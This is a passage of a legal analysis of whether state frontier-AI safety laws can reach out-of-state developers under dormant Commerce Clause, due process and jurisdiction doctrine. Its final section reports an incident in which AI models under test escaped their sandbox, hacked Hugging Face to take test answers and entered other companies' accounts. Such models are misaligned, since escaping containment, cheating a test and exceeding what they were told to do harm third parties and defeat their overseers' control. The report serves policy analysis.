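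Gorsuch reached the opposite conclusion from the principle that states are equal. If California's size made its law unconstitutional, he wrote, voters in small states would have more power over sales in their own stores than Californians had. This is a good answer to the claim that a large market alone makes a law invalid, but it does not address Frazier's complaint that Ohioans cannot vote in California. Gorsuch's remedy for that problem was to ask Congress for a national rule.

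### Direct regulation and the footnote

The farmers had also cited *MITE*. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished it because Illinois had directly regulated deals made elsewhere by people "with no connection to the State," while Proposition 12 covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California. He noted that some scholars consider *MITE* a case about the territorial limits of state power rather than about commerce, but he did not decide where in the Constitution those limits come from.

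In the main text he wrote that a state cannot, for example, exempt a neighboring state's residents from that state's taxes, or prosecute an outsider for acts elsewhere that neither caused nor were intended to cause harm within the state. He said the Court had used several parts of the Constitution to settle such disputes, including the Due Process Clause and the clause that requires states to give "full faith and credit" to one another's laws and judgments.

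The footnote matters most for statutes with no territorial limit. Read literally, SB 53 and most of the Illinois act would bind developers that do no business in the state. Applying them to such developers would look more like *MITE* than like the pork case. Judges generally prefer to read a statute in a way that avoids a serious constitutional problem, so the footnote is another reason for them to confine both laws to developers with some real link to the state.

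It is less clear how the footnote applies to a model that Halyard uses internally. Halyard has a connection to California because it sells an older model there, but the unreleased model has none. Gorsuch wrote about people "with no connection to the State," which would favor California. In *MITE*, the location of the transactions also mattered, which would favor Halyard. No Supreme Court decision settles which connection counts when a company does business in a state but does the regulated work elsewhere.

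### What the drug-price cases add

The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* described the Eighth Circuit's *Ellison* decision as one of the first major appellate rulings on the subject after *Ross*. Minnesota had barred drug makers from imposing an "excessive price increase" on generic drugs that reached consumers in the state. The makers generally sell in bulk to national wholesalers, who decide where the drugs go. Minnesota conceded that a Colorado manufacturer could face a penalty for what it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

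The Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota's law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause. The court read *Ross* as leaving in place the rule that a state cannot control prices in transactions wholly outside its borders. Minnesota argued that a nondiscriminatory law should now be presumed valid, but the court found no such presumption in *Ross*. It also compared Minnesota's law to the one in *MITE*.

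The Minnesota Attorney General's *Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* (2025) argued that the panel's decision conflicted with *Ross* and with recent decisions of the Third and Ninth Circuits, and asked whether the dormant Commerce Clause still included a separate ban on extraterritorial regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025) reported that the court denied the petition on August 1 in a two-sentence order that gave no explanation.

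The two sides then agreed on the terms of a final judgment. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota declared the law invalid for sales outside Minnesota and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against the association's members for those sales. The association and the Minnesota Attorney General confirmed in their *Stipulation* (2026), filed in May, that nobody had appealed the judgment.

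*Ellison* does not bind other courts, and not all of them have agreed with it. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* contrasts a 2018 appeals court decision against a similar Maryland law with a 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Illinois refused to block that state's version. The drug makers appealed. They had not yet filed their last brief as of July, according to a scheduling order in the Seventh Circuit's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026). Federal judges in Illinois must follow the Seventh Circuit, so its ruling could also affect a challenge to the state's AI law.

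The frontier statutes don't set prices, and a court could limit *Ellison* to laws that do. Halyard's case also differs because Halyard sells directly to New Yorkers, while the drug makers sold to wholesalers elsewhere. *Ellison* would be more useful to a developer whose model reached New York through someone else. If a company in Texas licensed Halyard's model, built a product on it and sold that product in New York, Halyard's position would be close to that of the Colorado manufacturer.

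### What is left of the doctrine

Schmitt thinks *Ross* ended the extraterritoriality doctrine for what Schmitt calls indirect legislation, which regulates local conduct, such as a sale, based on what someone did in another state. In Schmitt's view, the Court left the ban on direct regulation in place, so a state still may not regulate people who do nothing within its borders.

Schmitt considers this a mistake. California could require every company doing business there to give all its American employees a certain wage or reproductive health care, Texas could impose the opposite conditions, and neither law would formally apply outside its state. Schmitt would strike down an indirect rule if the state had no legitimate interest in the conduct it was trying to control. The Biden administration similarly argued in the pork case that California had no legitimate interest in the welfare of pigs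 in other states.

Schmitt acknowledges that the other scholars who have written on this part of *Ross* support the Court. Two of them, Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, argue that an evenhanded law with effects in other states now violates the dormant Commerce Clause only if it fails *Pike* balancing. Their view is hard to reconcile with *Ellison*, where the Eighth Circuit found a law probably unconstitutional because of where it applied, without any balancing.

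The source of the limit on direct regulation is also unclear. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause* uses legal scholar Donald Regan's example that Michigan may ban cigarettes from entering the state but may not ban their manufacture in North Carolina. Nearly everyone accepts this, yet no clause in the Constitution states it. The post criticizes the Court for no longer basing the limit on the dormant Commerce Clause while assuming that something else in the Constitution would provide it.

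These disagreements matter less for a law like New York's than one might expect. Halyard chose to sell there, so the law is indirect in Schmitt's sense, and most readings of *Ross* would allow it unless it failed the balancing test. It would have a good chance even under Schmitt's stricter test, because a model that Halyard tested badly in Seattle could help someone attack New York. Pig crates in Iowa posed no such danger to Californians, apart from some disputed claims about food safety.

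### State laws and the internet

Online sellers could once also argue that no state could regulate the internet without regulating everyone on it. The leading case was *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). New York had made it a crime to send minors certain sexual material by computer. A federal judge found that people who published online could not tell which readers were New Yorkers, so they could comply only by changing what they showed the whole country. She held that New York was regulating conduct outside its borders, that the law's burden outweighed its benefit, and that the internet, like the railroads, needed uniform national rules.

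Federal appeals courts used similar reasoning against laws in Vermont and Virginia in the early 2000s. But the argument never exempted online business in general. In *State v. Heckel* (2001), Washington's highest court upheld a law against deceptive commercial email and applied it to a sender in Oregon. The law covered messages to people the sender knew, or had reason to know, were Washington residents. In 2018 the Supreme Court let South Dakota collect sales tax from online retailers that had no stores or staff there, although the retailers warned that they would have to deal with thousands of tax jurisdictions.

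The factual basis of *Pataki* has also weakened. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that online companies can now find out where their users are and adjust what they offer in each state. It relies partly on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it does not overrule *Pataki*, but the justices recognized how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, a law review essay, likewise argues that the validity of a state internet law should depend partly on whether companies can reliably locate their users.

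Geolocation resolves only part of Halyard's complaint. Halyard knows which customers are in New York and can stop serving them, so it can't say, as the publishers in *Pataki* did, that it has no way to avoid New York's law. But if all its customers use the same model, testing it more carefully for New Yorkers means testing it more carefully for everyone.

The Sixth Circuit considered a related problem in *Online Merchants Guild v. Cameron* (2021). Sellers on Amazon objected to Kentucky's price-gouging law because they could not set a separate price for Kentucky, so the state's limit affected their prices everywhere. The court attributed that effect largely to how Amazon had designed its marketplace. New York could make a similar argument about Halyard's choice to offer one model nationally, although changing a price for one state is clearly easier than training another model.

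### The contacts a state needs before its law can apply

The Due Process Clause separately limits when a state may apply its law to a dispute. The state must have a "significant contact" with the parties or events, or several contacts that are significant together. Those contacts must give the state an interest in the matter, so that applying its law is neither arbitrary nor unfair.

The Constitution sets a low minimum for how connected a state must be to a dispute before it can apply its own law. In *Allstate v. Hague* (1981), the Supreme Court let Minnesota apply its insurance law after a Wisconsin man died in a road accident in Wisconsin. He had worked in Minnesota, his widow had since moved there, and the insurer did business there, though none of this had much to do with the accident.

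States sometimes fail the test. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), a Kansas court applied Kansas law to a claim by about 28,000 people over payments for natural gas. More than 99 percent of the gas leases and about 97 percent of the claimants had no apparent connection with Kansas. The Supreme Court held that Kansas could hear the whole case but could not apply its own law to every claim. So even a company that does a lot of business in a state can object if that state applies its law to the company's business elsewhere.

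Halyard might also cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), in which an Alabama buyer sued BMW for not telling him that it had repainted his new car. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW in order to change its conduct in states where that conduct was lawful. If Washington State does not require a safety framework, Halyard could argue that New York is punishing it to change conduct that is lawful in Washington. But the Court accepted that Alabama could protect its own buyers, and New York can argue that its law protects people who use Halyard's model in New York. A state would have more difficulty making that argument if it fined Halyard for each customer in the country, or for work on a model that nobody in the state could use.

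Effects within a state can also justify applying its law to conduct outside it. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court said that a state could punish acts elsewhere that were intended to cause harm within the state and did. Schmitt complains that Gorsuch edited this passage in *Ross* so that it seemed to limit state power rather than affirm it. The rule applies more easily to a hacking attack than to a developer's failure to produce a required document. The frontier laws apply before anyone has suffered harm, so a state would usually have to rely on the developer's having customers there and on its own interest in preventing harm to them.

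### The power of a court over an online seller

A state also needs a court with the power to bind the company, called personal jurisdiction. A company can be sued over almost anything in a state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. In any other state, the company must have deliberately directed activity at that state, and the lawsuit must arise from or relate to that activity.

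A company's own conduct has to create its connection to the state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that harming someone who lived in the state was not enough. Arguing that Halyard had failed to send California a report would therefore not help the state, because California itself created the duty to report.

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) made it easier to sue online companies in California. Brandon Briskin bought clothes from a California retailer on his phone while in the state. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that handled the payment, put tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile that it sold to merchants. Shopify said it treated Californians like everyone else.

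An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the case against Shopify could go ahead in California, dropping an earlier requirement that an online company single out a state for special treatment. Shopify allegedly knew that the plaintiff's phone was in California when it took data from the phone. The court reasoned that a company should not be immune from suit outside its home state just because it operates everywhere. Judge Consuelo Callahan dissented, objecting that companies could now be sued wherever a customer happened to carry a phone.

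The decision binds federal courts in the western states, including California and Washington, but not New York's courts. In New York, a state statute must also authorize the lawsuit, and that statute does not reach as far as the Constitution permits.

### Halyard and a developer in Chengdu

Halyard probably could not defeat personal jurisdiction in California or New York in a case about a model it sold there. Its customers there have accounts and pay every month, and it can tell where they are, which is a more direct relationship than Shopify had with Briskin. The same sales would give each state enough contact to apply its law to that model.

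A case about internal use would be harder for the state. If New Yorkers have never had access to a model, a lawsuit over its testing does not obviously relate to anything that Halyard sold them. New York's statute does not cover such models. California would have to persuade a court that its residents' subscriptions to an older model were connected with Halyard's handling of the new one. It might succeed if Halyard had built the new model from the old one, or had trained it on Californian customers' data.

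Halyard does no business in Illinois, so the state has no connection to it. Illinois courts could not bind Halyard, and Illinois law could not apply to it, even if the legislature had clearly meant to require the audit.

Suppose a developer in Chengdu, China, is large enough for the statutes to cover. It posts its model's weights online, where anyone can download them free and without an account. People in California download them, and so do American companies that run the model on their own machines and sell access to it.

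This developer has a much better objection to jurisdiction than Halyard does. It has no contract with its Californian users and may not know that they exist. *Briskin* does not clearly apply, because Shopify was taking valuable data from a phone that it knew was in California. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002) is closer. A man living outside the state had helped to post free code online that could unlock encrypted DVDs. The court refused to let the film industry's licensing body sue him in California, although he knew that the code could harm businesses there.

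Hosting by American companies does not clearly connect the Chengdu developer to California. The hosts are selling their own service, and the developer resembles the Colorado drug maker whose products reached Minnesota through a distributor. California could regulate the hosts more easily, but the statutes require whoever trained the model to write a framework, and the hosts did not train it.

The result changes if the Chengdu developer also runs a paid service with Californian subscribers. It would have the same kind of relationship with them that Halyard has, and California could probably sue over the model behind the service. Due process still protects a foreign company, but being foreign gives it no special exemption in a state where it chooses to sell. The developer could also argue that courts should scrutinize a state's interference with foreign trade more closely than interference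 with trade between states, a principle that the Supreme Court has recognized mainly in tax cases.

Congress can give courts broader jurisdiction over out-of-state companies than any state can. When a state enforces its own law, the court normally counts only the company's contacts with that state, so a few downloads in each of fifty states may not give any of them jurisdiction. A federal court hearing a claim under federal law can sometimes count contacts with the whole country. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that the Constitution limits federal courts' jurisdiction less strictly than state courts'.

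California might struggle to enforce even a valid judgment. If the Chengdu developer had no money or property in the United States, California would need a Chinese court to collect its penalty, and courts rarely enforce penalties owed to a foreign government. Halyard would not have this protection, because its offices and bank accounts are all in the United States and it has Californian customers to lose.

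## The argument that selling into a state brings training under its law

Supporters of state regulation can argue in three steps that selling a model into a state brings its training under that state's law. A state may set conditions on what companies sell within its borders. Those conditions may cover how a company made the product as well as the product itself. Training is how a developer makes a model. If all three claims are right, New York can bar Halyard from selling a model to New Yorkers unless Halyard has trained and tested it properly.

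Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ross* supports the second, because it let California ban the sale of pork based on how farmers had housed the pigs. The third is true but covers less than it seems to, because when Halyard guards a model that only its employees use, it is not making the product that its customers buy.

Much depends on whether a law sets a condition on a sale or gives an order to a producer. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a recorded discussion among appellate lawyers, Paul Mezzina illustrated the difference with a hypothetical version of California's pork law. This version would make it illegal to confine pigs badly if the pork later reached California, instead of banning the sale. An Iowa farmer would have to do the same things under either law, but Mezzina thought the hypothetical one would still raise serious constitutional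 questions because it regulates the farming and not the sale.

### Indiana's rules for e-liquid plants

In 2015 Indiana passed a law on e-cigarette liquids. A manufacturer whose products were sold in Indiana needed a state permit, wherever its plant was. To get one, it had to mix and bottle its liquids in a clean room that met Indiana's standards for commercial kitchens, including the type of sink. It also had to sign a five-year contract with an outside security firm that had employed a certified Rolling Steel Fire Door Technician for at least a year. State officials could inspect the plant at random.

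Three manufacturers from other states challenged an Indiana law and won in *Legato Vapors, LLC v. Cook* (2017). Indiana argued that it treated local and outside companies alike, and that the transactions were not wholly outside the state. Judge Hamilton wrote for the Seventh Circuit that Indiana was directly regulating factories and business contracts in other states. He found no appellate decision that had allowed comparable control over out-of-state manufacturing.

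Indiana required permits only from companies whose products were sold in the state, yet the court still struck the rules down for out-of-state companies. A state therefore cannot assume that a duty is lawful just because a sale triggers it.

Hamilton left Indiana other ways to protect its residents, including ingredient labels, child-proof packaging and purity standards for liquids sold there. Indiana asserted that it could not ensure quality without regulating the manufacturing process, but it offered no evidence. A footnote left open whether such a law could survive if a state proved that nothing less intrusive would work. A state would have a better case than Indiana if it could show that some dangers in a model cannot be detected after training.

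The court also worried that states might impose conflicting rules, with one requiring double-basin steel sinks and another single-basin porcelain ones. Hamilton thought the risk of such a conflict was enough, even if no two states' rules conflicted yet.

*Legato* helps Halyard less than it first appears to. Only one security firm in the country met Indiana's criteria, and it was based in Indiana. It took on six manufacturers, four of them local, in a market where more than 100 had been selling. Although Hamilton did not base the decision on these facts, they suggest the kind of protectionism that courts still reject. He relied on the "practical effect" test from *Healy*, which the Supreme Court rejected as a general rule six years after *Legato*. His objection to direct regulation may survive, because *Ross* left that question open. The Seventh Circuit could clarify the point when it decides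 the pending appeal over Illinois's drug-price law.

### California's ratings for fuel

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard gives each fuel a rating based on the greenhouse gases released in producing and transporting it. Two batches of chemically identical ethanol can receive different ratings if one was made with cleaner electricity. Companies that blend fuel for California must keep their average rating below a limit that falls each year. A blender that exceeds the limit can buy credits from one that stays below it.

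In *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), the Ninth Circuit disagreed with a trial judge who had held that California was trying to control ethanol production in other states through its low-carbon fuel standard. A Midwestern producer might change its methods to win Californian customers, but the standard did not require it to meet any particular rating. The court said that states could regulate their own markets "with the goal of influencing the out-of-state choices of market participants," but could not require anyone to follow their policies in transactions that took place wholly elsewhere.

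The challengers argued that California could not treat ethanol differently based on how it was made if the fuel itself was the same. The court replied that emissions from producing the ethanol harmed California regardless of the fuel's chemistry. A developer might similarly argue that two models that give identical answers are the same product, however carefully each company tested its own. *Rocky Mountain* suggests that this argument would fail if the state could connect a lack of testing to a danger to its residents.

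The decision also helps states that require reports. Blenders had to tell California about material changes in how a producer made or transported a fuel before that fuel could earn credits. The Ninth Circuit rejected the trial judge's comparison to needing one state's permission for a deal in another, because the deal awaiting approval was a sale in California. It relied partly on *Baldwin*, the Depression-era milk case in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's price rule but accepted that the state could demand health certificates from out-of-state farmers.

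The Ninth Circuit required stronger proof of conflicting rules than the Seventh did. The challengers had to show that conflicting laws already existed or were imminent. Halyard would struggle to do that, because the California, New York and Illinois statutes share most of their definitions and a single safety framework can satisfy all three.

The appeals court sent the case back for *Pike* balancing and for a decision on whether the ethanol rules discriminated in purpose or effect, so it did not approve the whole fuel standard. California has since replaced the original standard, and Justia's summary of a later appeal, *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2019), reports that the Ninth Circuit again rejected the claim that the state was regulating beyond its borders.

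### Climate reports that cover a whole company

The fuel standard applies only to fuel for California. Two state climate laws passed in 2023 go further by requiring large companies that do any business in California to report on their operations everywhere. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

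Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged both laws, arguing in part that California was regulating conduct in other states. Judge Wright of the Central District of California dismissed the territorial claims in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board* in February 2025. He noted that SB 253 counts a company's direct emissions "regardless of location," but he did not decide whether the law reached too far, because the state had not yet imposed any duties under it.

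The judge did reject the claim against SB 261. According to Mondaq's *Federal Judge Limits Constitutional Claims in Legal Challenge*, he found that the business groups had not shown a discriminatory purpose. The law firm O'Melveny reported that he dismissed the claim without prejudice, so the groups may try again.

The latest ruling in the case, issued by the Ninth Circuit on November 9, 2026, concerned free speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that a divided panel let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority treated these reports as factual statements that matter to investors, which the state can require more easily than other speech.

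The panel held that two other requirements were probably unconstitutional: reporting emissions by a company's suppliers and customers, and SB 261 as a whole. The majority thought the supplier and customer emissions were too far removed from a company's own business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the judges objected to SB 261 making companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy.

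The ruling is preliminary. The trial court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers and customers, and WilmerHale expected further appeals. For now, California can collect reports on emissions in Texas from any large company that does business in California, but no appeals court has decided whether doing business in California is enough of a connection to justify this.

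### Why Indiana lost and California mostly won

The table compares these laws, with California's pork law added, on the question of territorial reach alone.

| Law | What triggered it | What it controlled | Ruling on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana e-liquid law | Products on sale in Indiana | Plant design, cleaning and security contracts | Invalid for out-of-state manufacturers |
| California fuel standard | Supplying fuel for California | Average rating of that fuel, with reports on its production | Valid |
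| California pork law | Selling pork in California | Space given to the breeding pig | Valid |
| SB 261 (climate risk) | Doing business in California | Contents of a company-wide report | Trial judge dismissed the challenge |
| SB 253 (emissions) | Doing business in California | Contents of a company-wide report | None yet |

All five laws affect people who work in other states, and all five require some connection to the state that passed them, so neither point explains why only Indiana's law lost because of its reach outside the state. The level of detail doesn't explain it either, since the pork law specified how much room a pig needed and survived.

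A better explanation is that the pork and fuel laws controlled what could enter California's market, while Indiana's law controlled how the factory operated. An Indiana permit holder had to do all its mixing and bottling in the clean room, even for bottles going to Ohio. In theory, a pig farmer could keep some pigs in larger pens for California and treat the others as before. Indiana also took away choices that had little to do with the product. For example, a company could not use its own security staff, however good they were.

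No court has adopted this as a formal test. *Legato* also came before *Ross*, and a court deciding *Legato* today might give more weight to the fact that the manufacturers' products were on sale in Indiana. Even so, a state that wants to regulate training would be safer regulating the model on sale and leaving the developer to choose how to comply.

### What this means for a developer's duties

Of the frontier duties, publishing a safety framework is the least open to a territorial challenge. Halyard could comply by posting one document online, without changing how it trains anything. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an a16z article, objects that New York would be making companies in Seattle or Austin publish information about decisions and work that took place entirely outside New York. But the fuel standard also required information about distant production.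 Hamilton, too, distinguished Indiana's rules from a Vermont law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury. Another court had upheld that law even though manufacturers might have had to put the labels on bulbs for other states.

The First Amendment may be a greater threat to this duty. A framework is partly a factual account of a developer's own procedures, like the emissions reports that survived. But Halyard must also say when it would consider a capability dangerous, and must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. Those statements involve predictions, as SB 261's reports did. California could answer that Halyard is describing the safety of its own product, which customers have an obvious reason to care about. The climate ruling does not settle whether these statements are closer to the emissions reports or to SB 261's reports.

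The duty to follow the framework is different, because a company can breach it through its conduct in the laboratory. ESG Today's *California Climate Reporting Law Survives Challenge* quotes Judge Wright as saying that SB 261 "imposes no liability for failure to reduce emissions; only for failure to disclose". He was rejecting a claim that federal law preempted SB 261, but the distinction between conduct and disclosure matters here too. California can penalize Halyard for skipping a test in Seattle even if Halyard has published everything the statute requires.

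This looks more like Indiana's law, except that Halyard chose the test. Indiana told manufacturers which sinks to use, and another state could have required different ones. Requiring a company to keep its own published promises does not create that conflict. The state could also defend the requirement as a rule against misleading customers. If Halyard tells Californians that it tests every model for help with biological weapons and then sells them one it never tested, California has an ordinary consumer-protection interest in preventing that deception.

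The duty to secure unreleased model weights is the hardest to justify on the basis of a sale. If only Halyard's staff can use a model, it isn't being sold to anyone in New York or California. Indiana at least argued that a secure plant would prevent contamination of liquids that its residents would inhale. A state that requires developers to secure unreleased weights would have to argue that thieves could use a stolen model to attack its residents, which is plausible but unrelated to any sale.

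The argument is stronger for a model that Halyard already sells as an online service. Customers send it questions without receiving the weights, so the weights are arguably "unreleased" even though the model is on the market. A thief could strip the safeguards from the same model that New Yorkers use. The current statutes let the developer choose how to protect the weights. A state that instead required a particular lock, guard service or type of chip would repeat Indiana's mistake.

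A requirement to report incidents is easier to defend when the incident involves a model on sale in the state. A state could require developers to report accidents if they want to keep serving customers there, much as a fuel blender has to report changes in production to keep earning credits. The state needs that information while the product is on the market. An accident in Texas with a model that only employees use has no such link to a sale, although a company-wide reporting law like SB 253 might cover it if courts accept that kind of law.

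The free-speech ruling raises the question of whether a state can make Halyard report incidents that a customer causes. The Ninth Circuit was reluctant to make companies report on other people's emissions. But if someone used Halyard's model in a cyberattack, Halyard would be reporting on its own product, and it may have the best records of what happened. California also keeps the reports confidential, so Halyard would be informing an agency rather than making a public statement.

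*Legato* matters most for Illinois's audits because it binds federal judges there. The court rejected inspections insofar as they enforced Indiana's invalid rules about plants, but it did not rule out other kinds, such as product sampling. If Illinois can require a developer to follow its framework, *Legato* does not clearly prevent the state from requiring an auditor to check compliance. Illinois also lets developers choose among independent auditors, whereas Indiana's criteria left manufacturers with a single security firm.

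### When the duty begins with training

Halyard's best objection is that California's SB 53 applies once a company starts training a large enough model, before it has anything to sell. A company can normally avoid a condition of sale by staying out of the market, but SB 53, read literally, applies even to a company that stays out.

On this reading, SB 53 goes further than both Mezzina's imaginary pork law, which at least required the pork to reach California, and Indiana's law, which required a sale. Halyard could therefore accept *Ross* in full and still say that it does not help California.

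California's best reply is that a court should look at how the law affects the company before it. Halyard sells to Californians, and in practice it must have a safety framework to do so, however the legislature defined a developer. Allon Kedem, another lawyer in the a16z discussion, suggested that courts might confine such laws to products sold or used in the state. A court could confine SB 53 in this way and still enforce it against Halyard.

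California could add that some duties must begin early to be useful. A developer cannot assess a model before release if the duty starts only after release, just as a buyer cannot house a pig properly after slaughter. A law can regulate early steps and still be a condition of sale, provided that the penalty depends on the sale.

This reply works well for the models that Halyard sells in California, but poorly for a model that Halyard has trained and kept to itself, because there is no sale to attach the duty to. To regulate that model, California needs a different argument, based on the danger to Californians or on its power to demand company-wide reports.

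### Would a redraft solve the problem?

A legislature could avoid much of this dispute by forbidding anyone to offer a frontier model to people in the state unless the developer has published a safety framework and followed it for that model. The violation would be the offer, which takes place in the state. Halyard could comply or stop serving the state's residents. A court would find it much harder to distinguish such a law from the one in *Ross*.

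Redrafting would not save every rule. Indiana's permit requirement depended on sales, and a new law that made Halyard hire a particular kind of security firm would still invite comparison with it. Redrafting also would not answer Kevin Frazier's complaint, which he repeats in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, that one state's conditions on training govern everyone's model. His complaint concerns the size and spread of the burden, which a court would still have to consider under *Pike*.

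The wording of a filing requirement matters for the same reason. William Jay, the third lawyer in the a16z discussion, objected to laws that bar a developer from deploying a model anywhere until it has filed papers with one state. He thought the burden might be small, but that developers should not need permission from California or New York to do business in the rest of the country. Illinois's filing rule largely avoids this problem because it covers only activity at least partly in the state. *Rocky Mountain* supports such a requirement, since the state is approving activity within its own borders.

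Like New York's present coverage rule, the redraft would miss unreleased models. A state might try to cover them by broadening the condition, so that Halyard could sell its old model in New York only if it also had safeguards for a new model available only inside the company. The rule would still be a sale rule in form, but New York would be using its market to control work unrelated to the product on sale, much as with the nationwide wage rule that Schmitt imagined.

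The trial judge's decision on SB 261 gives some support for requiring companies to report on everything they do as a condition of doing business. Requiring them to change what they do elsewhere goes further, and no court in these cases approved that. A cautious legislature would limit the condition to the model on sale and require, at most, reports on unreleased ones.

### When someone else offers the model

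Halyard might reach New Yorkers only through a company in Texas that licenses Halyard's model and sells them an assistant built on it. Coverage under New York's law depends on whether the model is "deployed, or operating" in the state, and the law does not expressly require that the developer put it there. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that this wording, which the legislature kept in its later amendments, could make a developer liable even if it had no contract with anyone in New York and had forbidden use of its model there.

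*Legato* helps developers on this point. Indiana accepted that its law covered manufacturers who sold to distributors or online shops in other states if those buyers resold the liquid in Indiana. To stay outside the law, a manufacturer would have needed a nearly foolproof promise from every buyer not to resell there. Hamilton held that Indiana could not regulate those first sales because they took place entirely in other states. The Eighth Circuit later took a similar view of Minnesota's drug-price law in *Ellison*.

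The court did not decide whether a manufacturer's own online sales to people in Indiana also took place outside the state. It cited a 1992 decision on sales tax that the Supreme Court has since overruled in the South Dakota case. A developer that sells directly to New Yorkers would now have difficulty arguing that the sale happens outside New York.

Halyard's responsibility for a licensee's sales should depend on what it knew and could control. If it takes a share of the New York revenue, or runs the model for the Texas company each time a New Yorker asks a question, it is participating in the New York market and could choose not to. If the contract excludes New York and the licensee breaks it, Halyard has done little to deserve a New York penalty. Mezzina suggested in the a16z discussion that courts would ask whether a developer had directed its conduct toward the state or the product had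 simply ended up there.

Developers that post weights for anyone to download, like the one in Chengdu, have the strongest defense because they cannot recall the files or reliably keep them out of one state. Blocking visitors from New York would stop some direct downloads, but someone in New Jersey could still pass on a copy.

The fuel standard suggests a better way to handle these cases. California put the main duty on blenders and distributors who supplied fuel for its market, and let producers choose to take it on. New York could likewise bar the Texas company from offering its assistant to New Yorkers unless the model's developer had a published framework. The Texas company would then have a reason to choose a developer that complied, and New York would be regulating a business that had chosen to sell there.

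This would work less well for free downloads. A person who runs an open model at home is not offering it to anyone, so the state would have to regulate the website that hosts the files. If the developer had not supplied a framework and the site's owner could not write one for it, the owner could comply only by blocking New Yorkers from downloading the model.

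## What rules on products sold cannot reach

New York might not need to attach conditions about training to Halyard's sales, even if it can. It could instead regulate what the finished model does and how people use it, without regulating the development work in Seattle and Texas. Such a sale rule might require any model offered to New Yorkers to refuse to help build a weapon. A use rule would punish the person who built the weapon, whichever model helped. A development rule, meaning a process rule applied to AI, would govern how Halyard trains, tests and guards a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

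### The case for regulating only sale and use

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices, and leave the regulation of AI development to Congress. Their employer, a16z, invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in light rules for developers, but the argument still deserves an answer.

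Many of the harms AI already causes happen where someone uses it. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. If a chatbot poses as a therapist to a patient in Buffalo, the state can protect that patient without any theory about interstate commerce, wherever the developer trained the model. The costs of complying also fall mainly on business done in New York.

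General laws also tend to last longer. A fraud statute covers a swindle whether the swindler used a letter, a telephone or a language model. Perault and Ramaswamy contrast such statutes with a 1998 child safety law that lists fax as a way to give consent. They also note that New York legislators had to amend the RAISE bill within months of introducing it, to cover models that developers build from other models.

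*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) adds a technical reason to regulate models while they are running. The frontier statutes identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. But a trained model can become more capable if someone lets it reason for longer, picks the best of many answers or connects it to other software. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict running models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for initial screening.

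Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that development rules make anyone safer. They wrote in 2025 that RAISE did not contain "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use," and that a malicious developer could comply by doing the paperwork. This criticism was unfair to the bill as it then stood, since their article quotes its requirement that developers "implement appropriate safeguards." It applies better to the amended law, which lets developers choose their safeguards.

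If states stay out of AI development, the federal government could still regulate it. Ro Khanna, a congressman who opposed California's stricter 2024 bill, told Mission Local that a federal institute should regulate the training method he blames for the Hugging Face hack. But Congress has not created such a regulator, so a state that stayed out of development today would be trusting developers with everything that happens before release.

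### The Hugging Face incident

The hack of July 2026 is the best-documented case of an unreleased model causing harm outside the company that developed it. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking and ran the models in a test environment with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched outside software for them, and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke into its servers and took the answers from a database.

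OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face, which is based in New York, was the main victim. It detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. The models also got into four accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, a technology company, said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems. OpenAI's account does not give the location of the affected computers, so the state where the harm occurred is uncertain.

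Nobody was physically hurt, and the immediate consequences were limited. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that they could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

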